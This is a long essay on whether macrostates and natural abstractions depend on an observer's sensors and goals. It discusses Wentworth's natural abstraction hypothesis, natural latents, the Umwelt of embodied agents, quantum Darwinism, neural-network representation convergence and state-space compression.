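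He also gives a quantum version of the conjecture, which he finds easy to prove. For any starting state, we can divide the system mathematically into two parts that aren't entangled, and their entanglement will then generally grow. The proof is easy because it allows any division, including ones that don't match how any physical device interacts with the system. So the objection that the conjecture is trivial applies more directly to this version than to the example of the balls.

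Rovelli (2019), in *Where was past low-entropy?*, is more cautious. He traces the low entropy of the early universe to a single variable, the scale factor, which describes the universe's size and was far from its equilibrium value. In any large system, some variable is bound to be far from its average. Among a thousand independent quantities that follow bell curves, for example, about three will be more than three standard deviations away. The scale factor's value is therefore remarkable only because we treat the scale factor as macroscopic. Rovelli says it is not completely clear why we do. The reason may be our coupling to the universe, which would support his conjecture, but he grants that the variable may simply be special. The scale factor affects all the matter in the universe, whereas nothing outside Rovelli's model needs to respond to the yellow balls.

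## Do systems with different sensors arrive at the same macrostates?

Different observers often agree on macrostates, which is puzzling if macrostates depend on measurement channels. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that a wide variety of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts. The channel-relative view seems to predict this only for minds whose sensors make the same distinctions.

### Two cameras

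In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that when systems share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are alike. He imagines two systems with the same goals, free to explore the same surroundings. One sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. Suppose the first forms a concept of blue and the second doesn't. Harwood expects that most people wouldn't count this against Wentworth's hypothesis, because the difference obviously comes from the camera. But then the hypothesis implicitly requires that the systems' sensors let through roughly the same information. He suspects that for any concept, we could build a system whose senses keep it from ever forming that concept.

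The black-and-white camera's partition is coarser than the colour camera's. Suppose red, green and blue lamps shine on a spot, each on or off with equal probability, and all three look equally bright in black and white. The colour camera records which lamps are on, which is 3 bits. The black-and-white camera records only how many are on, which is 1.81 bits. The colour reading therefore determines the black-and-white reading, but not the reverse. The two channels into the four-state cycle are related in the same way.

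Harwood adds that systems also need similar surroundings, goals and physical constraints. To illustrate the constraints, he describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, with a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can have a separate rule for each square, but one that has to be short needs something like the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Both programs receive the same grid, so identical sensors don't guarantee identical concepts. Harwood thinks that with all these conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

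### Building the missing sensor

Wentworth replies in the comments that systems don't need similar sensors to converge on the same concepts, but he expects that the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be to do so. Humans can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He thinks each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that fully general agents need nearly all of them. Weaker agents use only some, and are more likely to use the same ones if their sensors are similar.

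This reply assumes that whatever an agent can't sense affects something it can sense. A radio receiver, for example, turns waves we can't detect into sounds we can hear. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the related example of Neptune. It was a latent variable for most astronomers because their model contained it but they couldn't observe it, while Johann Galle could observe it through his telescope. Astronomers had a reason to look for Neptune because its gravity disturbed the orbit of Uranus, which they could see.

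The agent must also be able to act. A black-and-white camera can recover which lamps are on by taking three pictures, through a red, a green and a blue filter, but it can't do this if it is bolted to a wall and has no filters. Finally, the agent needs a reason to make the effort. Wentworth says that agents can have different goals and constraints, but these must reward fairly general capabilities, and the agents must achieve those capabilities.

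If "capable" meant able to detect whatever humans can detect, the reply would be true by definition. Wentworth avoids this by appealing to the computation and data an agent would need. An agent could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, for instance, but he expects, without proving it, that this would take exponentially more computation or far more data. If he is right, capable agents have a reason to stop at the same summaries instead of adding instruments until they can distinguish every microstate. The infrared example shows only that one species extended its senses, not that a species that started with different senses would extend them to the same quantities.

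Another commenter points out that people who are both deaf and blind can use the same concepts as everyone else. Some learn to follow speech by touch, and Helen Keller learned to speak. This is good evidence that a concept doesn't belong to one sense, but weaker evidence of independent convergence, because Keller's teachers could see or hear. Harwood makes a similar point about honeybees. Humans now understand the dances bees use to indicate where food is, but only after years of study by people who set out to understand bees.

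### Which events can an agent distinguish?

To compare two agents, we need to say exactly what each can distinguish with its sensors and actions together. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, give a definition based on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's notion of an Umwelt, the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. They describe a sensor by the probability of each reading in each state of the world, and the world's dynamics by the probabilities of the next state after each action. Two states w and w′ are equivalent for the agent if

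P(readings | w, a₁, a₂, …) = P(readings | w′, a₁, a₂, …)

for every possible sequence of actions a₁, a₂ and so on. If there are finitely many classes of equivalent states, they partition the world's states, and the agent can distinguish exactly those events that consist of whole classes. With infinitely many, Ay and Löhr work directly with the collection of distinguishable events, because the partition alone contains less information.

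Suppose a black-and-white camera faces a ball that is either red or blue, and both colors look the same grey to it. If the camera can only watch, the two states are equivalent. If it can also slide a red filter over its lens, the red ball will look bright and the blue one dark, so the states are no longer equivalent. Only the available actions have changed, not the sensor. Similarly, the pulse in the spin-echo experiment lets a coil distinguish states that it otherwise could not.

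Under this definition, an agent that only observes can have a rich Umwelt, while one that acts without sensing anything has none. Ay and Löhr don't assume that making a distinction involves conscious experience, so the definition applies to thermostats as well as bees.

The definition concerns probabilities, so a difference that counts may not be apparent from a single run. In Ay and Löhr's example, an agent watches a system with five states through a sensor that reads 0 or 1:

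| State | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

From state 1, the readings behave like tosses of a fair coin. The second reading records whether the system went to state 2 or state 3, but these are equally likely, so the agent can't distinguish the reading from a coin toss. Readings from states 4 and 5 also behave like coin tosses, so states 1, 4 and 5 are equivalent to the agent. An outsider who knew the dynamics would still separate state 1 from state 4, because only state 1 leads to states that the sensor distinguishes.

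Ay and Löhr prove, under some technical conditions, that an agent can always replace the real dynamics with imagined ones that use only its own distinctions and give the same probabilities for its readings. In the example, the agent could suppose that state 1 leads straight to state 4. An agent can therefore assign the right probabilities to all its readings and still be wrong about how the world works. Two agents with different sensors could both be wrong in this way, with different imagined dynamics.

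### What two agents have in common

Two agents share a distinction if both can make it. Their readings can be correlated even if they share none. In one of Gömöri and colleagues' examples, the first observer separates {z1, z2} from {z3}, and the second separates {z1} from {z2, z3}. Both can distinguish only the trivial events, the one that always happens and the one that never does. Yet if the three states are equally likely, the two readings have 0.25 bits of mutual information.

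If z2 never occurs, both observers separate z1 from z3, and their readings always match. Ay and Löhr suggest using probabilities in this way to identify one agent's distinctions with another's, so that the two can reach some consensus. They expect most pairs of agents to have similar rather than identical Umwelten, and point to existing mathematical measures of the distance between collections of events.

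Whether different sensors agree depends on the world as well as on the sensors. Mercury and alcohol thermometers match because a gas is almost never in a state that would make them disagree.

### Natural latents

Agents also use variables that neither of them observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables correspond to something in another agent's model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the relation between the observations with a latent variable Λ, and the theorem uses two conditions:

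- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Everything the observations have in common goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature approximately meets them for a gas in equilibrium, because any sizeable chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and chaos makes the details of well-separated chunks nearly independent once the temperature is known.

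By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but each still determines Alice's latent. If her latent could still vary, X₁ would give information about X₂ through it, and they wouldn't be independent. So her latent can have only one value for each value of Bob's.

Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

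The result also holds approximately. If Λ is Bob's latent and Λ′ is Alice's,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when Bob's is known. The first term on the right measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and the other two measure how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives the result in a few lines from standard facts about entropy.

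Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The batches are independent given the bias, and the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so the bound's other two terms are zero. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

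### What the agents must already share

The theorem applies directly only to what both of Harwood's cameras record, because it assumes that Alice and Bob share variables and agree on their probabilities. Suppose Alice has the black-and-white camera and Bob the colour one, and both photograph a bicycle that is equally likely to be red, blue or white. Each patch of the frame has the bicycle's colour, with its own small variations in shade. Red and blue look equally dark to Alice.

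Bob can convert his pictures to grey, so both agents can make the same predictions about how grey each patch will be. Alice's latent is whether the bicycle is dark or light, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Any one patch reveals it, and the patches are independent given its value, so it is a natural latent. Bob's latent is the bicycle's colour, which has an entropy of 1.58 bits. The grey patches are also independent given the colour, so the theorem guarantees that Alice's "dark" corresponds to something in Bob's model, which here is "red or blue". No grey patch can reveal whether a dark bicycle is red or blue, so Bob's colour isn't a natural latent of the grey pictures, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it corresponds to anything in Alice's model.

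This is a substantial result for the observers' shared variables, but it derives agreement about concepts from agreement about measurements. Condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, makes a similar assumption, which *Condensation and Relevance* states explicitly. The theory starts with a few "given variables" that the agents share, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and aims to derive shared abstract concepts from them. The agents need to agree that these variables exist, but not on every question about them. So shared channels are still assumed, and the theorems explain how agreement can extend from them to variables that nobody observes.

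The agents must agree on the variables, on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂, and on their probabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a person and an AI system that receive the same feeds from a camera and a laser scanner. The AI may guess the shapes and distances of objects much better than the person, even though neither observes these directly. Two agents with identical channels can therefore make different predictions.

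In a discussion under *Natural Latents*, a commenter suggests that the theorem might still apply to topics where a more powerful agent doesn't predict much better than a weaker one. The reply is that this is correct if the theorem tolerates small disagreements about predictions, which it doesn't always do. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this the "tiny mixtures" problem. Two agents' predictions can differ by a seemingly negligible amount while their latents don't correspond at all. The agents could in principle settle the difference by experiment, because it concerns what they will observe. But if they disagree only about extremely rare events, they may have to wait a very long time for evidence.

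### Extensions from 2026

Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser kind of latent, which they call stochastic. It must still satisfy mediation, but the observations needn't determine its value. Instead, once you know either observation, the other must give no further information about the latent. A commenter under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") describes a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what it is.

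In this example too, either observation nearly determines whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Another commenter notes that the example works only if the mirror and the skin divide up the temperatures in nearly the same way. If the mirror fogs below 15 degrees and goose pimples appear below 10, the three temperature ranges behave like z1, z2 and z3, and the middle range spoils the match as z2 did.

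In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate latent of the original, deterministic kind also exists. Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026 Lorell, working with AI models, proved the result for two observations that each have finitely many possible values, and a computer checked the proof. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Later computer-checked work lowered this factor to 96, and another proof covers any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number.

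The result means that if two observers can each estimate some quantity equally well but only roughly, there is also a coarser quantity that each can nearly read off. The guarantee is still weak. Even with a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with an error below 0.96 bits, which could be almost all the information in a yes-or-no variable. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would reduce the error to 0.02 bits.

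Condensation extends the agreement to models with many latents. Each latent is attached to the group of observations it helps explain. For example, one latent might describe a single cluster of data points, and another might describe several clusters. If two agents' models are both ideal by the theory's standard, each latent in one model is a function of the other model's latents for the same group and for the larger groups that contain it. The agents can then agree on a hierarchy of concepts, but again only if they start from the same given variables.

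### Quantum Darwinism

The physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism offers a physical reason why the world contains so much redundant information, which the theorem on natural latents doesn't explain. We usually learn about an object from light it has scattered, not by touching it. Huge numbers of photons carry information about where a chair is, and each person who looks at it intercepts a different few. People agree about the chair's position because the environment has already made many copies of that information.

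The simplest model has one qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a superposition of both. Suppose it starts in an equal superposition and interacts in turn with 100 environment qubits, all initially 0. Each interaction flips the environment qubit if the system is 1 and leaves it alone if the system is 0. The result is

(|0⟩|00…0⟩ + |1⟩|11…1⟩)/√2.

An observer who intercepts a fragment F of the environment shares

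I(S; F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S, F)

bits with the system S, where H is the von Neumann entropy. The system alone looks like a fair coin and has an entropy of 1 bit. So does any fragment, because its qubits are either all 0 or all 1. If the fragment leaves out at least one environment qubit, the system and fragment together also have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. One environment qubit gives this much information, and 99 give no more. This constant level is the information plateau. Only when the fragment is the whole environment does H(S, F) fall to zero and the mutual information rise to 2 bits. The extra bit concerns the quantum relation between the two branches, which no observer with only part of the environment can detect.

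Real copies are imperfect. If the two states an environment qubit can end up in have an overlap of 0.8, where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no copy, one qubit provides about 0.47 bits, five provide 0.92 bits, and ten provide 0.99 bits. Separate observers still reach the same plateau, but each needs a larger fragment of the environment.

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues reported in *Observation of quantum Darwinism and the origin of classicality with superconducting circuits* that they had produced such branching states on a quantum chip and seen the mutual information level off. Because researchers choose the interactions that do the copying, an experiment of this kind can confirm that those interactions produce a plateau, but not that they occur in ordinary surroundings.

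The copied bit is a natural latent of the environment's fragments. With perfect copies, any fragment determines the bit, and separate fragments are independent once we know it. This is true even if no one looks at the fragments. The interaction determines which property is copied. In the model, that property is whether the qubit is 0 or 1, but a different interaction would have copied something else. The shared macrostates therefore still depend on a channel, but this channel connects the system to its surroundings, and all observers in those surroundings can use it.

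Observers still need not use all the available information. The light reaching Harwood's two cameras carries the same colour information, but only one camera registers it.

The calculation also assumes that the world is already divided into a system and separate pieces of environment. We could instead describe each environment qubit by whether it matches the system. After the copying, each of these new variables has the value "match" whether the system is 0 or 1, so none of them contains information about the system. The redundancy disappears even though the quantum state is the same. Chan and colleagues' two-particle example raised the same problem for Wentworth's redundant information.

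Locality is again the natural reply. An eye can absorb a photon through a local interaction, but it can't register whether the photon matches a distant chair without also interacting with the chair. That is a good physical reason to prefer the usual division, but it rests on facts about which interactions are possible, and quantum Darwinism takes those facts as given.

### Evidence from neural networks

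Artificial neural networks allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can train them on different inputs and inspect their internal states. Wentworth and Lorell list several signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have already narrowed down the possible meanings. Networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret, and engineers have successfully merged parts of separately trained networks.

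*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. The researchers gave about a thousand pictures to one network and their captions to the other, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours according to each network. If two networks represent the world similarly, a picture and its caption should have many of the same neighbours. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable, but reached only about 16%, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. Chance alone would give about 1%.

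The two kinds of input aren't independent either. The text networks never received an image, but they learned from text written by people who can see. Some of the match may therefore come from human eyesight and choices about what to describe, as well as from the structure of the world. Training a network on sonar or radio signals that nobody had described in words would be a stricter test of whether different sensors lead to the same concepts.

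## Does choosing what to predict bring the mind back in?

Two observers with identical sensors can want to know different things. In Shalizi and Moore's account, observers start with variables they can measure and that interest them. A measurement channel can explain why they are able to measure a variable, but not why it interests them.

Shalizi and Moore illustrate this with a story. Men in black bring some physicists a beaker of black goo that sometimes moves by itself, and ask what will make it quiver in different ways. The physicists can X-ray it, photograph it, attach voltmeters to it or scatter neutrons through it. The request and the available instruments settle which variables the physicists start with, and the goo's dynamics then determine the causal states. If the men had asked about its colour instead, the physicists would probably have arrived at different causal states. Shalizi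 and Moore write that Nature has a definite answer to every question we ask, but "no preferred questions". They use this to explain why thermodynamics and fluid dynamics can both describe the same water. The two theories answer different questions, and neither is more objective than the other.

Their mathematics uses the same function f for the readings that an observer records and the readings that the observer tries to predict, which makes the role of interest easy to miss. We can separate the two uses in the cycle of four microstates, where f gives A for 0 and 1, and B for 2 and 3. An observer who records f needs four causal states to predict f, but only two to predict whether the microstate's number will be odd or even. The instrument is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the observer is trying to predict.

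The macrostates depend on the question the observer asks, not on the answer they expect, so this differs from the belief-relative view. Someone who wants to predict odd or even but is mistaken about the order of the cycle still needs the same two states. But asking a question, like expecting an answer, seems to be something only minds do.

### One atom in a gas

In 2024 Martín Soto raised a version of this objection with Wentworth. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful summary of a gas because we care about large-scale patterns, and that it wouldn't be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle.

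Wentworth replied that it would, if that person wanted to predict the particle's later position from earlier data. Pressure, temperature and volume contain nearly all the information about the gas's earlier state that helps to predict its later state, which includes the particle's position. Soto objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help to locate a particular particle. Wentworth answered that "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track". A person's observations determine which microstates they can tell apart, and they can only choose to discard some of that information. Predicting one particle's position would take extremely precise measurements because, as Wentworth and Lorell also argue, chaos quickly wipes out all information about a gas's earlier state except its average energy.

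Wentworth is right that nothing else this observer can measure would improve the forecast. But if pressure and temperature don't improve it either, someone who cares only about the particle can discard them too. For a box of known size, the coarsest summary that loses no information about the target is then a single macrostate containing every microstate. Wentworth accepts this for a more extreme case, in which someone is interested only in the tenth binary digit of a particle's position. Nothing they can observe helps predict that digit, so they have no use for any summary.

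The argument from chaos also depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. At room temperature and pressure, an argon atom collides with another about every 0.2 nanoseconds, so it soon loses its original direction. Its rough location lasts much longer, because the atom has to diffuse across the box. If a particular atom starts somewhere in the left half of a box one centimetre wide, the chance of finding it in that half is still about 67 percent after half a second, and almost exactly 50 percent after five seconds. The atom's location is therefore a useful macrostate for questions about the next half-second, and pressure can't replace it. Measuring the location requires a suitable channel, such as a radiation detector if the atom is radioactive.

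Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on an observer's sensors. Soto added, and Wentworth agreed, that they may also depend on goals if we define them as summaries for predicting one variable instead of everything the sensors can register. Goals can therefore make the best summary coarser than the sensors allow, but never finer. Goals also set the time scale of the prediction, and in a gas they matter most over short times, before collisions have removed most of the alternative summaries.

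### Two ways to score the same grid

Without chaos, goals can make a much bigger difference. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood gives his 36-square game a second scoring rule. A program that recolours the squares scores a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the 4 × 4 middle. If the program is given the same grid and has to be as short as the first one, he expects it to develop the categories "rim" and "middle" instead of "top half" and "bottom half".

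These two sets of categories are statistically independent. Each half of the grid contains eight middle squares and ten rim squares, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A grid that scores a perfect 36 under one rule scores 18 under the other, which is the average for random colouring.

Wentworth replies that one of the main results that would refute his hypothesis is agents with different goals failing to converge, as long as those goals reward general capabilities. He says that only natural abstractions let agents reason correctly with little computation. In Harwood's game, however, each program's categories do this for its own scoring rule, so we can't use this standard to choose between the two sets until we specify a wider range of tasks.

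Wentworth explained to Soto why an agent might face a wider range. In some games, players don't learn what counts as winning until late, so until then it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools. He draws here on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, in which he tries to repair an older theorem from control theory and gives conditions under which the simplest optimal controller must contain a model of what it controls. He argues that agents that discover their goals late would learn many abstractions and could pick up others as needed.

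This argument doesn't by itself lead to short summaries. If Harwood's program might face either scoring rule, it needs four categories, such as "top rim" and "bottom middle". If any colouring of the grid could win, there are about 69 billion possibilities, and the program has to treat all 36 squares separately. Being unsure of the goal therefore favours a finer description. The description can be short only if the possible goals have something in common or the environment destroys most of the detail, as collisions do in a gas. Harwood's game doesn't destroy detail in this way, because every square keeps its colour until the program changes it.

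A commenter suggests putting both programs on the same board. Each would then need to predict which squares the other will change, and learning the other's categories would help. Each program's goal would be part of the other's environment and would affect the board whether or not anyone understood it.

### Putting the choice into a formula

Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, complain that earlier work on coarse descriptions doesn't consider what a description is for. If a good description only has to be Markovian, even the trivial partition passes. Their own framework, state-space compression, starts with four things that the problem has to supply:

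- how the microstates change, and how likely each starting microstate is
- an observable of interest, which is the quantity to predict
- an error function C(ω, ω′), which gives the cost of predicting ω′ when the true value is ω
- a weight W(t), which says how much a prediction for each future time matters

The scientist then chooses a map from microstates to macrostates, a rule for how the macrostates change, and a map from macrostates to predictions. The best combination minimizes

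K = κ × (computing cost) + α × (prediction error).

The prediction error is the average of C over the starting microstates and over future times, weighted by W. The measure of computing resources can include those used for the initial measurement. The constants κ and α set how much accuracy is worth giving up for a calculation that uses fewer resources. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016), which applies the framework to biology, points out that if accuracy were all that mattered, the best choice would be to keep the entire microstate.

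Nature sets only the laws by which the microstates change. The scientist sets the starting probabilities, often without saying so, and picks the observable and the weight to capture whatever is interesting about the system. Wolpert and colleagues let the error function and the measure of computing cost depend on the problem, and someone also has to choose κ and α.

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* uses a flock of birds as an example. The microstate gives every bird's position and velocity, which takes 6,000 numbers for a thousand birds. To predict the flock's centre of mass, 15 numbers might be enough: its present centre, its total momentum, and nine numbers for its overall shape. Those 15 numbers would be little use for following one particular bird. In another example, a partition slides slowly through a cylinder with gas on both sides, and the aim is to predict the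 temperature and pressure of each gas. If the scientist already knows the starting values and the partition's speed, then once the partition is moving, the macrostate only needs to include its position, not the pressure being predicted.

The weight can change the macrostates even when the observable stays the same. In the cycle of four microstates, suppose that storing one bit adds a penalty of κ and each wrong prediction of f adds a penalty of α. The best one-bit summary separates {0, 3} from {1, 2} if only the next reading matters, and {0, 1} from {2, 3} if only the reading after that matters. If κ is more than half of α, storing nothing and guessing is better, because guesses are wrong only half the time.

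Two laboratories that agree on all these inputs can settle by calculation which macrostates are best, whatever they believed beforehand. As *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* says of such methods in general, a shared criterion reduces dependence on the observer, but the result still depends on the criterion and constraints people choose. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (2026) makes similar choices for a system of moving, colliding particles, requiring coarse states to predict prescribed observables at a set spatial resolution, over a set time and within a set tolerance.

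Researchers can sometimes find a meaningful description without naming a target. *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility* (2025) merges a system's states in whatever way best preserves the difference between running forwards and running backwards. Applied to recordings of a mouse's brain activity, the method grouped neurons into units that were active when the mouse was in particular places, although it had no data on the mouse's location. This is good evidence that dynamics alone can point to a variable that matters to an animal. But the researchers still chose irreversibility as the criterion, and it couldn't pick out the pressure of a gas in equilibrium, because the gas's motion looks statistically the same in both directions.

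### Can interest be physical?

Perhaps a target can exist without a mind to choose it. We could define the target as whichever variable another system's behaviour depends on. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heater on or off. Temperature is then the thermostat's target, regardless of what anyone wants to know.

For a simple thermostat, this adds nothing to the measurement channel, because the device responds to the same variable it registers. It does add something for a controller that starts the boiler at five o'clock so that the house will be warm at seven. The controller registers the temperature at five, but its target is the temperature at seven, so its best macrostates have to include anything it can register about how quickly the house warms up.

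The idea also works fairly well for animals. Wolpert and colleagues describe the brain as compressing information about its surroundings to predict whatever affects the animal's fitness, while using as little energy as possible. We can extend this to the rest of their formula without anyone having to choose the quantities in it. The conditions in which the animal's ancestors lived supply the starting probabilities, and the time it takes for a danger to arrive supplies the weight. Mistakes and wasted energy both reduce the expected number of offspring, and this determines the ratio of κ to α.

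Soto's follow-up essay, *Why does generalization work*, suggests why animals can often register what matters to them. A living person is also a large-scale pattern, and the partition of microstates that separates living people from dead ones shares a lot of information with the partition by air pressure. For the same reason, pressure is both easy for us to track and able to kill us, while the exact position of an electron is usually neither. The match isn't perfect, since carbon monoxide can kill people even though they can't smell it. Soto also warns of a circularity, since we can call pressure important only because it is connected to something we already track or care about, such as whether a person can survive in a room. The physical reading keeps this circularity but lets the starting point be a fact about an organism instead of someone's opinion.

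The physical reading has more trouble explaining mistakes. If sunlight falls on a thermostat, it may switch the heater off in a cold room. The heater is still responding to the temperature of the strip, so on the physical reading nothing has gone wrong, but the owner would call this a mistake because the thermostat is supposed to follow the temperature of the room. An error function needs a true value to compare predictions with, and here the people who designed and installed the device decide that this value is the room's temperature. For an animal, natural selection can set the target instead, but not always precisely. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in its pond nearly all of these are edible insects. Its evolutionary history may not settle whether its target is insects, food or small moving things if frogs' survival never depended on the difference.

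It works least well for a scientist who is free to change the question. The physicists with the black goo could study its quivering in the morning and its colour in the afternoon, without changing the beaker or the instruments. Their decision may itself be a physical state of their brains, but then the physical fact that fixes the target is what someone has decided to find out. Their behaviour can't identify the target independently of that decision, because they could make their behaviour depend on almost anything they can measure.

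We also cannot always avoid the problem by listing every variable that will ever matter. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) groups together microstates that give the same values of a chosen observable over a chosen number of steps. In one model, the microstate is an endless row of 0s and 1s, numbered from zero, and the observable is digit 0. At each step, a separate mechanism copies one of the other digits into position 0. If it is about to copy digit 2, then 5, then 2 again, predicting the next three steps requires digits 0, 2 and 5. Later predictions may require other digits, even though the observable is still digit 0.

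If the mechanism copies the digits in order, we can say in advance that every digit will matter at some point. But Palessandro shows that if the mechanism can carry out any computation, no general method can tell us, for every digit, whether it will ever matter. Such a method would let us determine whether any program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. We can still calculate which digits matter at any particular time.

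This strict result doesn't apply to finite systems, where an exhaustive search would always give the answer, though it might take more time or memory than anyone has. People and their laboratories are presumably finite, so physics might in principle determine every question that scientists will ever ask, although in practice we have to wait for them to ask it.
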